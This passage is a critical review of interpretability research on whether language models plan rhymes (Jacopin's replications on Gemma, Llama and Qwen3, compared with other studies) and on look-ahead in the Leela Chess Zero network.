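In April 2026, Jacopin reported that the position-specific effect from Haiku also appears in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. He used open CLTs and a consumer graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory. Both are base models and need help to rhyme. Gemma never rhymed when given a single line, but rhymed 78% of the time when the prompt was a four-line poem with the last word missing. One of these poems ends "She wandered in the dark about, And found a hidden passage", leaving room for a word like "out".

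To find rhyme features, Jacopin compared the output vector of each of Gemma's 425,984 CLT features with every token in the model's vocabulary. For 287 features, the closest token was a complete English word. He used a pronouncing dictionary to group these words by sound, which gave 35 rhyme groups. Llama yielded only 79 such features and 12 groups.

He then suppressed the features for "-out" words and injected the feature for "around" at each token in turn. The probability of "around" as the next word stayed at about 5 in 100 million at every position except the last, where it rose to 46%. In Llama, a similar intervention raised the probability of "that" to 78%.

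The paper called the final position the "planning site" and compared its sharp peak to the one in Haiku. It acknowledged that Haiku's effective position was the newline, but treated the difference as just a shorter distance between decision and output. The difference is more serious, because intervening immediately before the rhyme would also work on a model that improvises the rhyme.

The paper also found that about 70% of the sweeps on Gemma peaked at the final position, and likened this to the 70% reported for Haiku. But the Haiku figure is the share of poems that ended in the injected word.

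Jacopin then proposed a general pattern he named "prolepsis", in which a model commits to an answer in its early layers and never corrects it. The causal evidence for rhymes is thin. Skipping layers 22 to 25 of Gemma reduced the number of rhymes from 2 in 10 to 0, while skipping only layers 24 and 25 raised it to 8. He also argued that planning can't be detected without a CLT, because six other methods had failed. But those methods counted as successful only if they made the target the model's top prediction, while the CLT only had to make it more likely.

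### An error in reading the features

Jacopin corrected the paper in July 2026. One error was that his code read the CLT features from the vector after an MLP layer had added its output. A CLT reads the vector that enters the layer.

Three rhyme features had seemed active at the final token of the Gemma prompt, with values of 0.98, 0.25 and 0.36, when the CLT was given the wrong input vector. Jacopin found that all three were exactly zero with the correct input. He confirmed which input was correct by checking how well the CLT could reproduce the MLP layer's output. At layer 25, the reconstruction from the correct input closely matched that output (cosine similarity 0.945), while the reconstruction from the wrong input was worse than predicting zero everywhere.

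The steering results still held because they depend only on the features' output vectors, but their meaning changed. If a feature is already inactive, there is nothing to suppress, and setting it to −25 pushes the model in the opposite direction. The experiment had therefore pushed the next word in two opposite directions, whereas the Haiku experiment had removed an active plan.

### Seven combinations of model and CLT

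In his second paper, published in September 2026, Jacopin asked separately whether one position matters and whether that position is the newline. He added two small Qwen3 models with CLTs from another developer, BlueLightAI, and tried eight steering strengths from 0.5 to 100.

| Model | CLT features | Original rhyme | Best strength | Probability of injected word, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
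| Gemma 2 2B | 426,000 | -out | 25 | 4.8 × 10⁻⁸ → 0.48 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 524,000 | -ee | 25 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ → 0.85 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 16,000 per layer | -ation | 25 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ → 0.009 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 20,000 per layer | -teen | 1 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁸ → 4.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 20,000 per layer | -teen | 5 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ → 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 20,000 per layer | -ation | 10 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ → 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
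| Qwen3 1.7B | 20,000 per layer | -ation | 2.5 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ → 8.2 × 10⁻⁷ |

Each combination had a single effective position, which was the final token in six of the seven. In the other, Qwen3 0.6B with the 20,000-feature CLT and the "-ation" rhyme, it was the second-to-last token. Only the first two combinations made the injected word likely enough to change what the model would normally write. The last four increased the word's probability by factors of 4 to 157, but it remained below one in 200,000.

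Each row comes from one prompt, so Jacopin also reanalysed the sweeps from his first paper. They covered 444 pairs of a prompt and an injected feature, across two CLTs for Gemma and one for Llama. In 247 pairs, injecting at the best position raised the injected word to more than ten times its typical level in that sweep, and that position was always the final token. Across all 444 pairs, injecting at the best newline position never raised the word above 3.3 times its typical level.

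### Would any direction peak at the final token?

An anonymous reviewer pointed out that the peak might have nothing to do with rhyme. Jacopin had chosen features because they promote particular words, and promoting a word naturally works best just before the model outputs one. Earlier in the text, the effect has to pass through attention heads to influence that output.

He tested this on the first three combinations in the table, replacing the injected feature with ten random features from the same layer. In 25 of the 30 cases, the random feature raised the probability of the word it most promotes, and the increase was largest at the final token. The other five cases had no peak. Neither the random features nor random directions of the same length made the original target word at all likely.

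So the location of the peak is largely generic, but its height isn't. No random feature raised the probability of the word it promotes most above 0.3%, compared with 48% for the real feature in Gemma and 85% in Llama. In the Qwen3 combination, the real feature's effect was only four times that of the best random one, and Jacopin doesn't count this result as evidence of a rhyme-specific effect. When he scrambled Gemma's weights, the large peak vanished, so it depends on something the model has learned.

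### A census of features at the newline

The position sweeps might have missed a plan because they used the wrong features for steering. Jacopin therefore compared all the features active at each newline with those active mid-line. He counted a feature as "plan-like" if its output vector pointed towards the coming rhyme, which meant that either the 20 words it promoted most included two from the rhyme group or the vector closely matched the target word.

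In Gemma, none of the features active at newlines were plan-like, compared with 0.28% in the middle of lines. In Llama, the shares were 1.02% at newlines and 2.06% mid-line. In Jacopin's figures for Qwen3, the newline rate is slightly higher than the mid-line rate in three combinations, although he writes that it never exceeded it. The largest of these differences is 0.76% versus 0.69%. Differences this small don't suggest that rhyme features gather at the newline.

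The census covers only one prompt per combination. It would have caught a feature like Haiku's "rabbit" if the feature's output vector pointed at the planned word. It would have missed a plan spread over many features, or one that works by activating other features instead of promoting the word directly.

### Steering before the model writes the line

All the sweeps so far used prompts that stopped just before the rhyme word, when most of the line was already fixed. To give the model something to plan, Jacopin cut the prompt at the newline after the third line, steered at that newline, and let the model write the whole fourth line.

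He did this with four combinations: the first three in the table, and Gemma with its larger CLT of 2.5 million features, which has separate features for individual words. He used several prompts and random seeds and collected 8,640 lines, a quarter of them without steering.

The intervention changed how the lines began. In Gemma with the smaller CLT, 703 of 720 steered lines started with the injected word "around", compared with none of the 720 unsteered lines. In Llama, 470 of 540 steered lines started with "that", compared with one unsteered line. The most likely steered line for one Gemma prompt was "Around the town, she went about", which still ends on the poem's original rhyme.

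The intervention had a weaker effect on how lines began in the other tests. About half the lines began with the injected word when using the larger Gemma CLT, and only one of 180 did in Qwen3 0.6B. The Qwen3 result is a poor test of planning because the intervention hardly affected the model.

Steering did not clearly redirect the rhyme in any of the four combinations. The best case was Gemma with the smaller CLT, where lines ending in the "-ound" group rose from 21 to 38 out of 720. But some of those lines just repeated "around" at the end. Without them, the count rose from 17 to 23, an increase that chance could easily explain.

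Jacopin also tried stricter counts, under which steering appears to remove rhymes that the model would otherwise have produced. The strictest counts only lines that don't contain "around", and by that count the number of new rhymes fell from 17 to zero with steering. This drop isn't convincing evidence, because only 17 of the 720 steered lines lacked "around", and at the normal rate fewer than one of those would have ended in the new rhyme. It is fairer to conclude that steering had no clear effect on the rhyme in either direction.

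The experiment could have detected redirect rates as low as about 1% to 6%, depending on the combination, so it rules out a rate close to Haiku's 70% for these interventions. When the researchers injected "green" at Haiku's newline, Haiku built a line that ended in "green", whereas Gemma immediately wrote "Around".

### Replacing the whole newline vector

Jacopin's patching experiment on Gemma 2 2B doesn't depend on choosing features. With all layers patched at once, 11 of 1,260 lines took the new rhyme, compared with 4 without a patch. Patching one layer at a time gave a similar result, with 10 lines.

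Gemma doesn't rhyme reliably, which limits how large the effect could have been. Without a patch, 28% of the lines kept the poem's own rhyme, so even a perfect switch might have produced the new rhyme only about that often. The patch produced it in 1% of lines, still far below 28%. The original rhyme remained about as common as before, which also suggests that the patch didn't disturb it.

The patch had only a small effect on how lines began. The fourth line opened with the last word of the other poem's third line 33 times, compared with 4 times without a patch.

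Jacopin checked that replacing the vector with an identical copy changed nothing, and that a vector from a poem with the same rhyme had no significant effect. But the experiment lacks a positive control. Patching the last word of the third line, which did change the rhyme in Ma and Rui's larger models, would have shown whether this setup can change a rhyme. He couldn't repeat the test on Llama 3.2 1B, which rhymed at most 8% of the time on these poems.

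### How much depends on the CLT, the feature and the strength

The probabilities in the table vary widely, and Jacopin attributes this more to the CLT than to the model. Both large effects came from CLTs published under the name mntss, and the small ones came from BlueLightAI's. But he never tested both developers' CLTs on the same model, so his comparison can't separate the effect of the CLT from that of the model.

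The comparison is cleaner on Qwen3 0.6B, where, with the same prompt, the target word "myself" reached a probability of at most 0.009 with one BlueLightAI CLT and 1.5 in a million with another. The CLT clearly matters there, but the larger effect also depended on a lucky choice of feature. Jacopin first injected the strongest feature of the rhyme group, which raised the probability only 3.5-fold. Injecting the feature closest to "myself" instead raised it almost 34,000-fold. For the "-teen" rhyme, however, the broader feature worked about three times better than the word-specific one.

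The best steering strength also varied between combinations. It was 25 for Gemma and Llama but 1 for one of the Qwen3 combinations, where stronger steering only reduced the effect. Suppression mattered more in some combinations than in others. In three Qwen3 combinations, injecting the new feature without suppressing the old ones preserved 96%, about 33% and about 7% of the effect.

The way a researcher ranks features can reverse a conclusion. Jacopin compared a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) with a per-layer transcoder on Llama, using the five top-ranked features of each. The per-layer transcoder's features raised the target word's probability by 0.99, while the CLT's had almost no effect. He had ranked the CLT's features by their output at a single layer, although they write to many layers. When he ranked them by their strongest output at any layer, their effect rose to about 0.9.

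Given these results, comparing models using one hand-picked feature each is risky. For example, steering worked better in Qwen3 0.6B than in the 1.7B model for both rhymes, although Hanna and Ameisen found that planning increases with model size. But all four probabilities were tiny, and the difference could come from the quality of the two CLTs.

### Output vectors and attribution

Jacopin's search by output vector and the attribution method used on Haiku tend to find different kinds of features. A search by output vector finds features that directly promote a word, such as "around". Injecting such a feature at the newline makes the model write "around" immediately, which is what happened.

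Attribution traces backwards from the final word to find whatever contributed to it, including features that act through other features. A feature might represent "rabbit" as a goal and activate features for comparisons and animals, without strongly promoting the word "rabbit" at its own position. Attribution could find this feature through the features it activates. A search by output vector could miss it, and so could Nainani and colleagues' method, which starts with attribution but then discards every feature that doesn't promote a later token.

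Jacopin writes that he couldn't use attribution because no tool produces the graphs for these CLTs on consumer hardware. This seems mistaken for Gemma and Llama. Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* announced CLT support in the circuit-tracer library in August 2025, and Hanna and colleagues list the three mntss CLTs he used on the library's package page. He also checked his own software against that library.

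A researcher could use an attribution graph to trace a rhyme in Gemma 2 2B back from the finished line and see whether the graph leads to the newline. The answer might still be unclear, because error nodes often block the important paths in such graphs, according to Lindsey and colleagues.

### Why "not recovered" and not "refuted"

An earlier version of Jacopin's second paper concluded that these models improvise. After reviewers objected, he changed the conclusion to say that he had "not recovered" planning at the newline, and he doesn't claim to have refuted anything. Refuting the Haiku result would require evidence about Haiku, which is far larger than any model he tested.

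Even for the small models, Jacopin considers that they may be too small to plan a rhyme, that they may plan in a form his features can't detect, or that they may choose the rhyme only when they have to write it. The patching experiment counts against a hidden plan at the newline in Gemma 2 2B, because it replaced everything at that position, including anything the CLT couldn't represent. But it doesn't exclude the possibility that the model commits to a rhyme earlier, at the last word of the previous line, and Jacopin has no comparable test for the other models.

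He says he reproduced the shape of the Haiku figure but not its mechanism. But the docs.rs page for his software, *candle-mi*, still describes planning in poems as reproduced on a consumer graphics card.

Jacopin would like to find the smallest model that shows the whole Haiku pattern, including planned-word features at the newline. He suggests searching with patching, since it needs no transcoder. Trying larger models may not be enough, because Ma and Rui found that the newline controlled the rhyme in Gemma 3 27B but not in Llama 3.1 70B.

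## Why the rhyme studies reach different conclusions

The rhyme studies disagree more about what counts as planning than about what happens at each position, though their conclusions seem to contradict one another. Maar and colleagues call implicit planning universal, Hanna and Ameisen report that Qwen3 models plan little when they complete couplets, and Jacopin recovered no plan at the newline in any small model.

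Each row of the table groups model sizes that behaved alike, but not every study covered every size in its row. Each of the two middle columns shows whether intervening at that position changed how the second line ended.

| Model | Size | Study and method | Last word | Newline | Backward planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Undisclosed | Lindsey and colleagues: CLT features | No effect from whole-word features | Strong | Present in the examples shown |
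| Claude Opus 4.6 | Undisclosed | Fraser-Taliente and colleagues: edited descriptions | Not tested | Partial, one couplet | Not measured |
| Gemma 2 | 2B | Jacopin: CLT features, patching. Nainani and colleagues: autoencoder features | Not tested directly | None | None found, one couplet |
| Gemma 2 | 9B | Maar and colleagues: steering | Strong | Strong | Present |
| Gemma 3 | 1B to 12B | Maar and colleagues: steering. Ma and Rui: patching | Moderate to strong | Negligible | Present |
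| Gemma 3 | 27B | Maar and colleagues: steering. Ma and Rui: patching, steering | Strong | Strong | Present |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | Hanna and Ameisen: transcoder features. Maar and colleagues: steering. Ma and Rui: patching. Jacopin: CLT features | Grows with size | Negligible | Maar and colleagues: present. Hanna and Ameisen: mostly absent |
| Qwen3 | 32B | Maar and colleagues: steering. Ma and Rui: patching, steering | Strong | Negligible | Present |
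| Llama 3 | 1B to 8B | Maar and colleagues: steering. Ma and Rui: patching. Jacopin: CLT features | Mostly strong | Negligible | Present |
| Llama 3 | 70B | Ma and Rui: patching, steering | Strong | Negligible | Not tested |

Jacopin's second paper, from September 2026, appears to be the latest rhyme reproduction.

The studies agree most on which token positions control the rhyme. Two teams, using different couplets, found that the newline controls the rhyme in Gemma 3 27B, and neither found a comparable effect in Qwen3 or Llama 3. Interventions on the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in nearly every open model that rhymes reasonably well. Haiku appears to be an exception, though Maar and colleagues point out that the original study did not analyse the activations on the last word.

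The clearest disagreement is about backward planning in Qwen3. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that these models plan forward but not backward when they complete couplets. The disagreement is easy to miss because Maar and colleagues describe their own results as consistent with Hanna and Ameisen's, and Jacopin credits the Qwen3 study with reproducing rhyme planning.

### The look-back objection

A model could write rhymes without planning them. Given the line "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick", it would write most of the second line without using the rhyme. At the last word, its attention heads would retrieve the sound of "brick" from the first line, and it would choose a word that fits.

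If a researcher steers the activations at "brick" towards "-ain", a model that retrieves the rhyme sound without planning will end its line on a word like "rain". A model that plans would do the same, so even a large effect on the last word can't distinguish between the two.

Let r be the rhyme information at the end of the first line, m the middle words of the second line, and w its final word. In a model that only looks back, the influences are:

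r → w and m → w

Backward planning adds a link from the rhyme to the middle words:

r → m, r → w and m → w

Changing the target rhyme changes a line's last word whether or not the model plans ahead, but it changes the middle words only if the model does plan. Changes in the middle words are therefore evidence of planning, and several studies found them. In the 8B and 14B Qwen3 models, steered lines diverged from the originals earlier than random sampling would explain, and Maar and colleagues saw predictions change before the rhyme word in all their models.

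Steering can change a line's middle words for reasons other than planning for the rhyme, though. A large steering vector may disrupt the model's processing. Hanna and Ameisen compared steered lines with randomly sampled ones, but sampling doesn't alter the activations, so steering with a random vector of the same size would have been a better control. A steering vector may also encode both a line's topic and its rhyme. This is less of a concern for the Qwen3 features, which Hanna and Ameisen selected by sound, than for vectors averaged over whole lines.

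In some of Ma and Rui's published lines, the model looks as if it chose the rhyme word late. They patched "joy" over "bliss" in "The children laughed in bliss" and supplied the opening "until they all", and the model finished with "became a toy", which rhymes but makes little sense. In another example, the model wrote that a woman walking home "saw a strange and eerie light", where the new rhyme fits the sentence well. A few examples can't settle whether the model plans its rhymes.

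Even if the middle words lead up to the rhyme, the model may not have chosen an ending before starting the line. It could instead attend to the first line several times and use that information immediately each time. Gemma 2 9B may do this, since two of its attention heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second but influence the predictions only at certain points. In the four couplets that Maar and colleagues analysed closely, the steered and unsteered versions diverge two to five words from the end. That counts as backward planning, but it is weak evidence that the model chose the ending early.

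The newline effect in Gemma 3 27B is better evidence of early preparation. But the newline may encode only the rhyme sound, which the model could retrieve from there when it generates the last word.

A switch between two words that share a sound is more informative than a switch between words with different sounds. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "rabbit" in Haiku, the model wrote "habit" instead. Both words rhyme with "grab it", so looking up the required sound would not explain the switch. Injecting "green" into Haiku and "mouse" into Opus 4.6 showed that the models can use a word placed at the newline, but the suppression test is better evidence that Haiku puts one there itself.

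No study has convincingly shown that an open model plans its rhymes. Maar and colleagues tried to switch Gemma models between the rhymes "night" and "light" and only partly succeeded.

A timed intervention would test early commitment more directly. A researcher could let the model write half of the second line, then change the rhyme information at the end of the first line. If the second line still ended on the original rhyme, the model must have carried its choice forward. None of the rhyme studies reports such a test. Maar and colleagues blocked attention to the end of the first line, but they did so for the whole second line.

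Ma and Rui replaced the activations at the first few tokens of the second line, one position at a time and at every layer. This never switched the rhyme in any model, even Gemma 3 27B. So the opening words don't seem to carry a rhyme choice strong enough to override the rhyme information at the end of the first line. The test could have missed a weaker copy of that information, because the original was still available.

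### Two measures of backward planning

The brick couplet shows how the two teams could reach opposite conclusions about Qwen3. Steering Gemma 2 9B towards an "-ain" rhyme changed the couplet's ending from "enduring every trick" to "enduring sun and rain".

In Maar and colleagues' regeneration test, the model completes "And stood for years, enduring sun and" with no first line and no steering. The model passes if it produces the intended rhyme more often than chance across many such fragments.

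Hanna and Ameisen keep the first line and leave the steering on. To test this couplet, they would steer the model towards "-ain" while it completed both "enduring every" and "enduring sun and". They would count the result as backward planning only if the model produced an "-ain" word more often after the second fragment than after the first.

"Enduring every" is a reasonable start for a line with the new rhyme, because "strain" and "pain" both fit after it. With the steering on, the model can retrieve "-ain" from the first line and complete the fragment with one of those words, so the original fragment may score almost as well as the steered one.

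Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that, without the first line, the model ends "enduring sun and" on an "-ain" word 80% of the time and "enduring every" 10% of the time. Let q be this natural tendency of a fragment, and let f be the probability that fetching the rhyme from the first line is enough on its own. With the first line and the steering in place, the success rate is roughly

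f + (1 − f) × q

The gap between the two fragments' rates is therefore multiplied by 1 − f. If f is 0.9, the rates become 98% and 91%, and a gap of 70 percentage points falls to 7.

Fetching can't have been that reliable in Qwen3, because steering produced the new rhyme only about 40% of the time even in the larger models. If f were 0.4, the rates would be 88% and 46%, and Hanna and Ameisen could hardly have missed that difference. Their result suggests that steered Qwen3 lines usually lead up to the new rhyme much less strongly than "sun and rain" does.

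Suppose instead that steering raises the natural tendency from 5% to 15%. With f at 0.4, the rates would be 43% and 49%. If Hanna and Ameisen used about 100 couplets, as in their circuit analysis, the standard error of the difference would be about 7 points, so they couldn't distinguish a 6-point difference from zero. Maar and colleagues generated 20,000 steered couplets per model, enough to easily detect a 10-point rise over chance.

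A slight tendency could therefore be described as "present in all models" on one measure and "mostly absent" on the other. A slight tendency would also fit the small differences that Hanna and Ameisen saw in their 8B and 14B models, and their more careful statement that the results suggest "a lack of strong backward planning".

Topic may also account for some of the disagreement, because it can raise the regeneration score of an unsteered line. It would not affect the Qwen3 comparison in the same way, since both fragments follow the same first line.

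Hanna and Ameisen's test is closer to what backward planning means, because it measures whether changing the rhyme made the line suit the new rhyme better, but the regeneration test is more sensitive. A combined test would compare how often "enduring every" and "enduring sun and" lead to "-ain", both without a first line or steering. Both teams have released their code, so this should be fairly easy to run on Qwen3 and on Gemma 3 27B, which Hanna and Ameisen didn't study.

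### Size, family and instruction tuning

Larger models tend to rhyme better, and interventions at the last word tend to work better in them. Small size may therefore explain many of the weak results from models with 1 or 2 billion parameters.

Neither size nor family alone explains the newline results, because Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 3 12B both lack the effect. Only two open models show it, both from Google, so it is hard to say whether something in Google's training causes the effect or whether the two models that learned to use the newline both come from Google by chance.

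Instruction tuning doesn't explain the newline pattern either. But a lack of it may have contributed to some of the negative results, because Jacopin tested small base models that rhymed only with carefully chosen prompts.

### Commas and line breaks

Tokenisation might explain the different conclusions. In Ma and Rui's prompts, only the Gemma models give the line break its own token, while Qwen3 and Llama 3 merge it with the comma before it. A separate token might be a convenient place to store information about the next line because it doesn't also have to represent the comma.

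However, this doesn't fit the smaller Gemma 3 models, whose newline has no effect. In the example prompts published by Maar and colleagues, the first line doesn't end with a comma, so the line break has nothing to merge with. The newline still had little effect in the Qwen3 and Llama 3 models in that study, so merging in the test prompt can't be the main reason.

Tokenisation could still have mattered during training. If line breaks were mostly merged with punctuation in a model's training data, the model may never have learned to store a rhyme at a line break, and removing the comma from a test prompt wouldn't change that. Testing this would require training two models that differ only in their tokenisers.

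The tokenisers also differ in how they split the rhyming words. Gemma's vocabularies contain roughly 260,000 tokens, compared with about 128,000 for Llama 3 and 152,000 for Qwen3, so Gemma keeps more rhyming words whole. Maar and colleagues suggest that this might help Gemma learn richer representations and rhyme better. They also compared the initial vectors that models assign to the last tokens of rhyming words. These vectors were about equally similar in most models, so they probably don't explain the differences. The main exception was Gemma 3 1B, where the vectors were less similar.

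### Features, strengths and samples

How researchers find features matters for claims about planned words, but it can't explain which models use the newline. In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues could also change the rhyme by intervening at the newline with directions from a probe or a sparse autoencoder. For the line "In silence, the strongest hearts sometimes softly weep", they used the difference between an "-ight" feature and an "-eep" feature, which produced the new rhyme in 832 of 1,000 attempts. The negative results in Qwen3 and Llama 3 include patching experiments, which don't use features.

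Steering strength can't explain the newline pattern either, because patching has no strength setting. It could affect the evidence on middle words, since stronger steering is more likely to disturb the line. The multipliers are not comparable across methods because the vectors have different lengths. Maar and colleagues used 1.5 with averaged activations, 100 with autoencoder features and 400 with probe weights.

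Small implementation details can change a result. Jacopin found that changing the software that ran the model moved one probability from 0.777 to 0.687, although the weights were identical. For Qwen3, his code at one point measured the probability of "self" instead of the intended "myself". Readers therefore shouldn't rely much on differences of a few percentage points between studies.

The samples are also smaller than the number of generated lines suggests. The 20,000 steered couplets per model in Maar and colleagues' study come from 200 first lines, and each of Ma and Rui's patching rates comes from five pairs of lines. Such small sets of prompts leave the exact rates uncertain and could hide a slight effect, but they are unlikely to have produced the contrast between Gemma 3 27B and the Qwen3 and Llama 3 models, which both teams found in their couplets.

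## Chess: extending look-ahead in Leela to the fifth and seventh moves

Researchers studying rhymes have found it hard to show that a planned ending shapes the words before it. Chess makes a similar question easier to test, because the right move in a puzzle often makes sense only because of a later one. Giving up a knight, for instance, is usually a mistake unless it leads to something like checkmate.

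Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine, normally combines a neural network with a search that tries many sequences of moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search. They concluded that in some difficult positions it uses look-ahead, meaning that it represents its own future moves and uses them to choose the current one. A year later, Diogo Cruz extended their experiments on the same network to moves further in the future.

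### One token per square

The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, and its tokens are the 64 squares of the board. Each square has its own residual stream vector, and attention heads can move information between any two squares. In a single pass through its layers, the network gives every legal move a probability. It calculates the score for a move from the final vectors at the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on, called the target square.

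A bot that uses a slightly smaller Leela network without search has reached ratings above 2600 on the chess website Lichess, far above those of most amateurs. The developers trained Leela's network to predict the results of searches by an earlier version, so some form of look-ahead would have helped with those predictions.

The network starts afresh from the new position after each opponent reply, carrying nothing over from its previous move. So it can't commit to a later move the way Claude 3.5 Haiku seemed to commit to "rabbit". But a move it may make later could still influence the move it makes now.

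### A knight sacrifice

In the example that Jenner and colleagues use throughout their paper, White can force checkmate:

1. White moves a knight to g6.
2. Black takes the knight with a pawn, the only possible reply.
3. White moves a rook from d4 to h4, which is checkmate.

The principal variation is the best sequence of moves for both sides. Its numbering counts both players' moves, so the third move is White's second.

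The researchers started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and kept 22,500. They discarded puzzles that a much smaller network could solve, because simple rules of thumb might be enough to solve those. Of the rest, they kept only puzzles where Leela found the right moves and the opponent's reply was fairly obvious, so that there was one known future move to look for.

For activation patching, they made a small change to each position, such as adding a pawn, that spoiled the best move but hardly affected the smaller network's output. They then patched vectors from the changed position into a run on the original position, one square and one layer at a time, and measured how far this lowered the log odds of the best move, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the move's probability.

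In the knight puzzle, the changed square was h6, which lies between the rook's destination and Black's king. In the early layers, patching h6 had the largest effect, which is expected because the two positions differ there. In the middle layers, the most important square was h4, where the rook will land two moves later. In the last layers, it was g6, which the network uses to score the knight move.

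The same sequence appeared on average across the puzzles. In layer 10, patching the third move's target square lowered the log odds of the best first move by an average of 1.88, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect in each puzzle from any other square, excluding the changed square and the first move's target, averaged only 0.55, enough to reduce 50% to about 37%. The third move's target square therefore matters much more than a square that happens to be important in a particular puzzle.

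### A head that links h4 to g6

Only attention can carry the information from h4 to g6. When Jenner and colleagues patched one attention head at a time, head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had by far the largest average effect.

Each head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 attention weights, one for each ordered pair of squares. In 29.8% of puzzles, the largest weight in L12H12 was the one that moves information from the third move's target to the first move's target. Setting this weight to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, equivalent to a fall in probability from 50% to 18%. Across all the puzzles, setting the other 4,095 weights to zero had a much smaller effect. The researchers describe this head as moving information "backward in time".

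They also found 22 heads whose attention follows the way knights move, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. These heads could help the network work out what a piece would attack after a future move. To test this, they took puzzles that continue beyond the third move and blocked the heads matching the piece that makes the third move. The blocked heads could not carry information out of that move's target square, except back to the square the piece came from. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

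### Reading the third move with a probe

The probe imitates the way an attention head compares two squares. Let h_y be the vector at square y, and h_1 the vector at the first move's target. The probability that the third move lands on y is

softmax over y of (h_yᵀ Uᵀ V h_1 + c)

The researchers trained the matrices U and V and the offset c on 70% of the puzzles. On the rest, the probe applied after layer 12 identified the third move's target square with 92% accuracy. A probe trained on a copy of Leela with random weights reached only 15%, so much of the first probe's accuracy must come from what Leela learned in training.

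The probe is still the weakest of the three lines of evidence. In a podcast interview, *38.3* (Filan, 2024), Jenner said that the probing result alone would be suggestive but hard to interpret. Subtracting the probe's direction from the activations often made Leela play worse, but so did similar random changes. The team had no result in which adding a probe direction made Leela choose a different move. The rhyme experiments are stronger in this respect, because injecting "green" into Haiku produced a line that ended in "green". The interventions on Leela show that it needs information about the future move, but not that inserting a different future move would change its choice to match.

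Jenner also told Filan that the effects are often large but inconsistent. Some puzzles show no effect, even after the filtering. The results are weaker when the opponent's reply lands on a different square from the first move. The two squares are the same, as in the knight sacrifice, in 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original collection. When the squares differ, the special weight in L12H12 matters less than the other 4,095 weights combined. The headline averages are therefore more representative of sacrifices than of chess in general.

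### The public code and the lczerolens port

Re-running the experiments should be fairly easy. The public code, *leela interp*, includes scripts for the main experiments, each of which takes at most a few hours on a fast graphics card. Users can also run them on fewer puzzles.

Yoann Poupart set out to port the experiments to lczerolens, his library for analysing Leela networks, so that others could apply them to more models. In his post about the port, *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead* (Poupart, 2024), he explains the original methods and promises to reproduce the findings. But the sections for attention patterns, probing, patching and other models each contain only "Empty for now", so the post has no patching effect or probe accuracy to compare with the original figures.

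The library has made the network easier to use. One of its demonstrations, *Visualise Heatmaps*, loads a model named after the paper and displays the attention of a head in one position. This confirms the model runs in the library but doesn't test look-ahead. The library's *Tutorials* page also lists a notebook named after the paper.

The clearest re-run is part of Cruz (2025), *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*. Cruz repeated the patching on three-move puzzles and reproduced the original pattern, in which the third move's target square stands out in the middle layers. He used the same network, largely the same code and the original study's 22,000 puzzles, but separated out those with longer solutions. He also thanks Jenner for discussions. The re-run is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on who runs the code, but it can't do much to rule out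 an error in the shared code or to show whether other networks look ahead.

### Sorting puzzles by their squares

Longer puzzles vary more, so Cruz sorted them by where the pieces land. He gave each move a digit for its target square, starting with 1 and using a new digit only when a move lands on a new square. The knight sacrifice is a 112 puzzle because the first two moves land on g6 and the third on h4. In a 123 puzzle, all three moves land on different squares. In a five-move 11223 puzzle, the opponent answers each of the player's first two moves by capturing the piece that just moved.

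He used the original puzzles to study the third and fifth moves and collected about 2,200 more whose solutions are exactly seven moves long. To find enough of these, he had to relax the filters. He allowed puzzles where the smaller network gave the best first move a probability of up to 20%, compared with the 5% he reports for the original puzzles, and he no longer required the opponent's reply to be obvious.

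### The fifth and seventh moves

Patching the target square of the fifth move reduced the probability of the correct first move in most types of five-move puzzle. The size of the effect depended heavily on the type. Cruz suggests that the last three moves largely determine it:

| Last three moves | Example | What happens | Effect of patching the fifth move's square |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAC | 11223 | The opponent captures the piece that just moved, then the player moves elsewhere | Strong |
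| ABC | 11234 | All three moves land on different squares | Moderate |
| ACC | 11233 | The player captures the piece the opponent just moved | Weak |

The third move follows the same order, with the largest effect in type 112 puzzles, a smaller one in type 123 and the smallest in type 122. The seventh move follows the order only partly, since AAC and ABC puzzles behave about the same. Cruz derived the rule from the same results he tests it on, so new puzzles would test it better.

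The evidence for the seventh move is weak. Cruz probed the network on puzzles of type 1123456 and found that accuracy fell with each later move by the player. For the seventh move, it was only slightly better than for a network with random weights. Patching the seventh move's square had a small effect in most puzzle types. Cruz says this is close to the limit of the network's look-ahead, which seems right. His summary that the network can process information "up to seven moves ahead" makes the result sound stronger than it is, because the count includes the current move and the opponent's replies. The seventh move is the player's third after the current one.

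Head L12H12 also carries information between move squares in the longer puzzles. In 11223 puzzles, it carries information from the fifth move's square to those of the first and third. In a few types of seven-move puzzle, it carries a little from the seventh move's square. Cruz infers that the head responds to a pattern of squares, whether the pattern occurs at moves 1 to 3, 3 to 5 or 5 to 7. Some puzzle types don't fit this rule. In 12334 puzzles, for instance, the head mostly carries information from the third move's square, but the rule predicts the fifth.

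L12H12 has its largest effect in puzzles where the line ends in checkmate, while L12H17, in the same layer, matters more when it doesn't. In three-move puzzles of the 122 and 123 types, no single head has a strong effect. So L12H12 is one part of the mechanism for certain positions, and nobody has worked out the rest.

### The opponent's replies

Looking ahead in chess requires considering the opponent's replies. But when no other move landed on the same square as a reply, patching that square had no significant direct effect in any type of puzzle. Probes could still identify the squares of the opponent's moves with high accuracy in puzzles of type 12345, though the opponent's fourth move was harder to identify than the player's fifth.

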